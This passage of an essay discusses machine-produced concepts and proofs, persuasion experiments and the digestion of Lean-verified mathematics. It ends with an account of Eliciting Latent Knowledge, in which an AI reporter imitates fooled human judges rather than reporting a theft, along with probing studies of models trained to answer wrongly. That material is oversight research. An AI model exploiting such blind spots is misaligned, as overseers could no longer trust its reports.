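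The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

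Participants could also hardly tell when claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and a participant's feeling that the persuader had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Participants were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so feeling that one has learned something is weak evidence that one has.

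Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A concept that people still use years later has therefore passed a harder test than one that only impresses them at first.

The experiments concerned policy and charity, and most participants were not experts. Philosophers who have time to write objections may be harder to persuade. But Hackenburg and colleagues could check factual claims against other sources, while someone reading a machine's argument about personal survival usually can't check it that way. As a precaution, the same system could argue for its concept with some philosophers and against it with others. If it convinced both groups equally often, their conviction would not be evidence for or against the concept.

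### What researchers have measured so far

The best-known early experiment tested whether a language model could imitate a philosopher. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings and asked both the model and Dennett ten philosophical questions. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that included four of the model's. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, and people with no background in philosophy were close to chance.

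That was striking for such an old model, but the experiment could not have detected a new concept. A perfect imitation of Dennett would contain only ideas he had already had, and an answer with an unfamiliar idea would have been easier to identify as the machine's.

Later evaluations mostly test whether models can judge or apply ideas that people already have. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) finds that newer and larger models are generally better at judging philosophical arguments, although some failures of reasoning remain. In Dai's terms, this improvement is progress in evaluation. The paper also raises the concern that safety training might make models less willing to question widely accepted ideas, but its ranking does not support this.

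*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) introduces a test of whether models understand the philosophies of law that guide judges. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each of 220 American judicial opinions, which gave 9,240 labels. Such labels work well for testing whether a model knows existing theories. But if a model saw a distinction that all the annotators had missed, its answer would probably be marked as an error.

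Tests of moral reasoning have a related weakness. According to *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), they usually score a model's verdict and not the reasoning behind it. A new concept might appear only in the reasoning and still lead to the usual verdict, so these tests could miss it. The paper adds that people tend to credit language models with moral expertise, which is another reason not to rely on readers' impressions.

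Some philosophers already find the models useful. The description of Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill lists "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy" among its topics. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* suggests that models may be "worthy partners in philosophical discussion", and reports that many of their more striking phrases did not turn up in a Google search. That doesn't show that the ideas were new, because a new phrase can express an old idea.

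### Why there is no machine equivalent of Kripke's concept

No concept that originated with a machine has become part of philosophy in the way that rigid designation has. Reviews of the field describe more modest uses of language models. *LLMs4All* (2025) treats them as tools for extending human reflection, and *From Text to Discovery* (2026) still discusses the Dennett experiment as evidence of what they can do. Such reviews can easily miss a concept that a few specialists have started to use. A philosopher might also publish an idea that came from a model without saying so, or without knowing which of them produced it first.

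Machines may lack the ability to form new philosophical concepts. Developers train them to predict human writing and to give answers that people or automatic checkers approve, and neither kind of training clearly rewards a new way of dividing up a philosophical problem. Capable models are also recent, and human philosophers can go years without producing a concept like Kripke's.

Machines may also have produced good concepts that nobody noticed. Mathematicians are spending months on the chain of theta lifts because Lean has confirmed that the proof is correct. If a model gave a philosopher an equally unfamiliar argument about personal identity, the philosopher would have no such reason to persist and might sensibly conclude that the argument was confused.

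Researchers could try to separate these explanations by training a system only on texts written before 1970, asking it many times about names and necessity, and checking whether it produced anything like rigid designation. They would also ask other systems trained on the same texts to judge Kripke's argument. If the first system never produced anything like the concept, that would suggest a lack of ability, although the smaller supply of old texts might be part of the reason. If it did produce the concept and the judges dismissed it, the test would be at fault.

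## What follows for human understanding

Unlike philosophers, number theorists have a proof checker. If it verified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, they could rely on the result before anyone understood the proof. They would still lack that understanding, but people usually understand little of what they know.

### Knowledge on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most of what anyone knows rests on evidence that other people have. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig thought this could mean either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it. Either way, someone has each piece of the evidence, and a doubtful reader can ask them about it.

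When a computer does the calculation, there may be nobody to ask about the individual steps. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements that matter to its reliability. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. A weather simulation is essentially opaque to people because nobody could follow its trillions of additions and multiplications. But forecasters chose the equations and know which variable stands for humidity, so if the predicted rain doesn't arrive, they can check whether the humidity was wrong.

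If a result depended on a concept that no human had, there would be no specialist to consult, and nobody would know what the variables meant. People could still have excellent grounds for believing the result without understanding it, if software had checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

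### Using a theorem without its proof

Many uses of a theorem need only its statement. Alpöge says his method also proves the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that large parts of number theory and some results in computing are conditional on that hypothesis.

Gary Miller described a test for primes in 1976 that relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91, by Fermat's little theorem. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so 2⁴⁵ would have to leave 1 or 90. It leaves 57, so 91 is not prime. The test has an extra step when n − 1 is divisible by 4. A composite number can pass with one base and fail with another, but Eric Bach later proved that, if the hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails for some base up to 2(ln n)².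 For a 100-digit number, that means testing at most about 106,000 bases.

A programmer can rely on this consequence of the theorem without knowing what a theta lift is. Mathematicians worked out such consequences for decades before they had a proof, so someone who now has the theorem but not the concepts behind it still has all of its consequences.

### Extending a result

To extend a theorem, mathematicians usually look for a step in its proof that they can strengthen or replace, which is hard if they can't see what each step is for. When Youness Lamzouri read Claude's August paper on the zeros of the zeta function, he gave up after a couple of hours. "It was not human," he says in Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. He turned to the older articles that Claude had used and noticed that one extra constraint on the equations would let him skip much of the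 complicated mathematics. His proof gave the same figure as Claude's, 67.25% of zeros simple and on the critical line, and also showed that at most 11% are neither simple nor on the line.

Lamzouri went further than Claude, but only after rebuilding the argument in terms he could use. Claude's paper helped him mainly by showing that the result was true and pointing him to the articles to read. If the argument had needed a concept missing from those articles, reading them might not have been enough for him to rebuild it.

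Machines may also extend results themselves. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann proof, if other mathematicians confirm it, took nine days, far less time than people expect to need to understand the original proof. People would then have the extended theorem as well, but would depend on machines for the next one.

### Asking the next question

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not destinations. According to The Indian Express, he said that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and that solving problems too quickly with automated tools may keep ideas from emerging. He called further blind optimisation of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics."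 Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians have always found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so machines could use up the supply of conjectures.

A famous failure supports this. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed numbers factorise into primes in only one way, even in certain larger number systems. They don't always. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for instance,

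6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of these four factors breaks down further. Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" to repair such failures, and they grew into a central part of modern algebra. If a machine had handed Lamé a correct proof, he would have had no mistake to learn from. But Kummer was already studying these number systems, partly for other reasons, so the idea would probably not have been lost.

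Better concepts don't always give better predictions at first. Patel points out in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* that Copernicus's circular orbits were less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system. Astronomers who cared only about predictions had good reason to keep Ptolemy's system. Kepler preferred Copernicus's, which let him ask what shape a planet's path around the Sun was.

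### Noticing that a statement is wrong

Suppose someone defined the zeta function in Lean as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, and this one diverges at s = 1/3. Under this definition, 1/3 would be a zero off the critical line, and a machine could "disprove" the Riemann Hypothesis in a few lines. Every line would be valid, but a number theorist would know at once that the definition was wrong.

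Alpöge's proof avoids this mistake because experts had already reviewed the definition in Mathlib, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains. According to a preprint described by The Indian Express, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations has a different mismatch, between the Lean proof and the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, someone who studied the paper would understand an argument that Lean had not checked.

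People can catch such mistakes because they know what the zeta function is and can follow a paper. If a theorem were about an object that only machines had a concept of, people could read the object's definition but wouldn't know what should follow from it. This may be the most serious of the losses, because machines can extend theorems and propose conjectures but can't compensate when people no longer know what they meant to ask.

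### Wanting to understand and wanting to know

Some mathematicians would consider even a perfectly reliable supply of theorems a failure if it didn't help people understand mathematics. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), says that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof came from people's wish to understand why the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compares the situation to that of people who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want it.

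Thurston's best example is the derivative. People can think of it as a slope, a speed, or the best straight-line approximation to a curve, among many other things. For example, the derivative of x² at 3 is 6, so increasing x from 3 to 3.01 should add about 0.06 to x², and 3.01² is 9.0601. Thurston says he had to absorb each of these ideas separately, although they start to look the same once someone writes out the formal definition. A formal proof in Lean may therefore leave out much of what a mathematician knows.

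*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on geometrization as an example of a grand insight whose full proof never appeared. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they answered that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They worried about insight without a reliable proof. Thurston's side seems stronger for the Riemann proof, where the problem is a reliable proof that gives little insight.

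Yang-Hui He, a mathematician and physicist, is happy to let machines prove theorems. "I just want to know the answers," he says in Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?*. He compares himself to someone who loves Bach's music without having composed it. But a listener can still follow the music, while someone who knows only that a theorem is true hasn't followed the reasoning behind it. He also expects people to keep interpreting results and deciding which are interesting, but they can't do that from a list of answers.

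### Digestion as a job

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao divided work on a problem into stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it, the community absorbs it, and it becomes part of theory and teaching. He said AI and Lean speed up generation and verification but can't complete the other stages alone. According to the Simons Foundation, he also said that engineers and physicists learn mathematics from textbooks rather than the latest research papers, so a result that never reaches a textbook may never be put to its most valuable uses.

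Nautilus uses Tao's word "digestion" for absorbing a proof, simplifying it and placing it in context. The article's author, a mathematician for 45 years, says many colleagues want PhD programmes to put more weight on digesting and explaining solutions. Tao expects taking apart giant Lean proofs to become a profession, according to *How the World's Top Mathematician Uses AI*, a listener's notes on his March interview with Patel.

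Mathematicians have already started making OpenAI's proofs easier to understand. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a "short, digested, human-verified version" of OpenAI's counterexample and trace its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. Tao published *A digestion of unit distance constructions* on his blog in July 2026. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł reduced the argument in OpenAI's 49-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to half a page.

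Digesting a machine proof restores only part of the missing understanding. Tao has written that a correct machine proof may lack the "penumbra" of insight that people gain by finding a proof themselves, including knowledge of which approaches fail and why. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he compares the work on the Riemann Hypothesis to strip-mining and says, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The machines' failed attempts could be published too, but someone would have to select the instructive ones.

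Brian Conrad of Stanford thinks Alpöge should have done more of this work before announcing anything. He told The New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge had warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts of the argument, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense." Conrad is not a neutral observer, because he supervised Masullo's doctorate, according to a news report quoted by Off the Kuff.

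Mathematicians usually expect authors to answer for their results. The Leiden Declaration, signed by a group of mathematicians this year, asks for authors who "assume responsibility for their correctness," as quoted in Future of Citizenship's *Here There Be Monsters*. For the Riemann proof, Lean provides better evidence of correctness than any author could. Conrad's criticism is more persuasive about the explanation, which no program had checked. But the early release let many other people start on the explanation at once.

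### What fits in a head

Zador argues that people feel they understand something when they have a theory of it compressed enough to run in their heads. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and covers both a falling apple and the moon. A theory too large to run in anyone's head might predict just as well without giving people that feeling.

The shorter versions of the Riemann proof suggest that length only partly determines whether people can understand a proof. The version Sernau's team intended for human readers is about four times as long as their shortest. Radziwiłł's half page is enough only for someone who already knows a lot of number theory. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't, as the persuasion experiments showed. A better test of understanding is whether they can use the compressed idea to get new answers.

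Ted Chiang's story *Catching crumbs from the table*, which Nature published in 2000, imagines what might be left for human scientists to do. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Enhanced "metahumans" now make the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human scientists interpret translations of the results, which puzzle even brilliant people, and take apart metahuman inventions to see how they work. The editorial argues that this work is worthwhile because it adds to human knowledge and may reveal uses that the metahumans overlooked.

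People trying to understand machine proofs now do somewhat similar work, though they can ask the machine for another explanation. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia, told Quanta Magazine that he first has an AI system explain a paper's new ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself. He needs those details to be able to use the ideas.

Whether a summary or an analogy gives real understanding depends on what people can do with it. Someone who thinks of electricity as water in pipes can correctly predict that a narrower wire will carry less current, but may also expect electricity to spill out of a cut wire. This partial understanding becomes much more useful once the person knows where the analogy fails. Alpöge's comparison of theta lifts to multiplicity is also partial, since it explains only the length of the chain. If people could not acquire a concept, they might have only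 such analogies for it, and would have to rely on the machine to identify where each one failed.

### When an overseer and a system use different concepts

A reader who doubts a machine's summary of a proof can check the proof itself in Lean. People who supervise an AI system's actions usually have no such check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center use a story about a diamond to explain this problem.

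An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that people can't operate. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people prefer the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might well represent the theft internally, since this could help it predict the video. People would therefore like to train a *reporter*, a second network that reads the system's activations and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?"

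People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the system represents would do just as well as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | The translator's answer | The imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | No | No |
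| A thief took it and left a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

If people train the reporter on the cases in the top two rows, the translator fits the data no better than the imitator. If they also include cases like the one in the last row and are fooled, their wrong answers make the imitator fit better.

The system's concepts affect which reporter is easier to learn. If the system tracks objects as people do, the translator only has to find the part of the activations that represents the diamond. If the system represents the vault with variables that scramble human ones or have no human counterpart, translation could be more complicated than imitating a person's judgement, and training might then favour the imitator.

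Christiano and colleagues require only that the system answer honestly when people ask about things they already understand, such as diamonds, not that it teach people its concepts. That could be possible even if humans couldn't acquire some of those concepts, just as a doctor can tell a patient that a drug is safe without explaining the chemistry.

Nobody has found a general solution. The 2021 report describes many training methods and, for each, a way it could still produce the imitator. In 2022 the Center received 197 proposals in a prize competition and gave prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

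Experiments have had more success with simpler cases. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to identify true statements without using any human answers. They gave a model pairs such as "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" and searched its activations for a direction that assigned the two statements probabilities adding up to 1. On average, this was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. But directions unrelated to truth can also meet this condition. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" to the texts at random, and the method often identified the added word instead of the true statement.

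*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Linear probes could often still find the right answer in the activations. By one measure, the best probes recovered 89% of the accuracy the models lost by answering wrongly, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is encouraging because overseers will need answers to questions harder than the ones they can check. But the researchers knew every correct answer, and the questions used concepts people already have. The Jacobian lens of 2026 has a similar limit, because it looks for words in the model's vocabulary.

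Even a perfect translator would answer only the questions people thought to ask. If a system detected a danger that people had no concept of, an overseer could ask about the diamond, the camera and the thief, get true answers, and still not learn of the danger.
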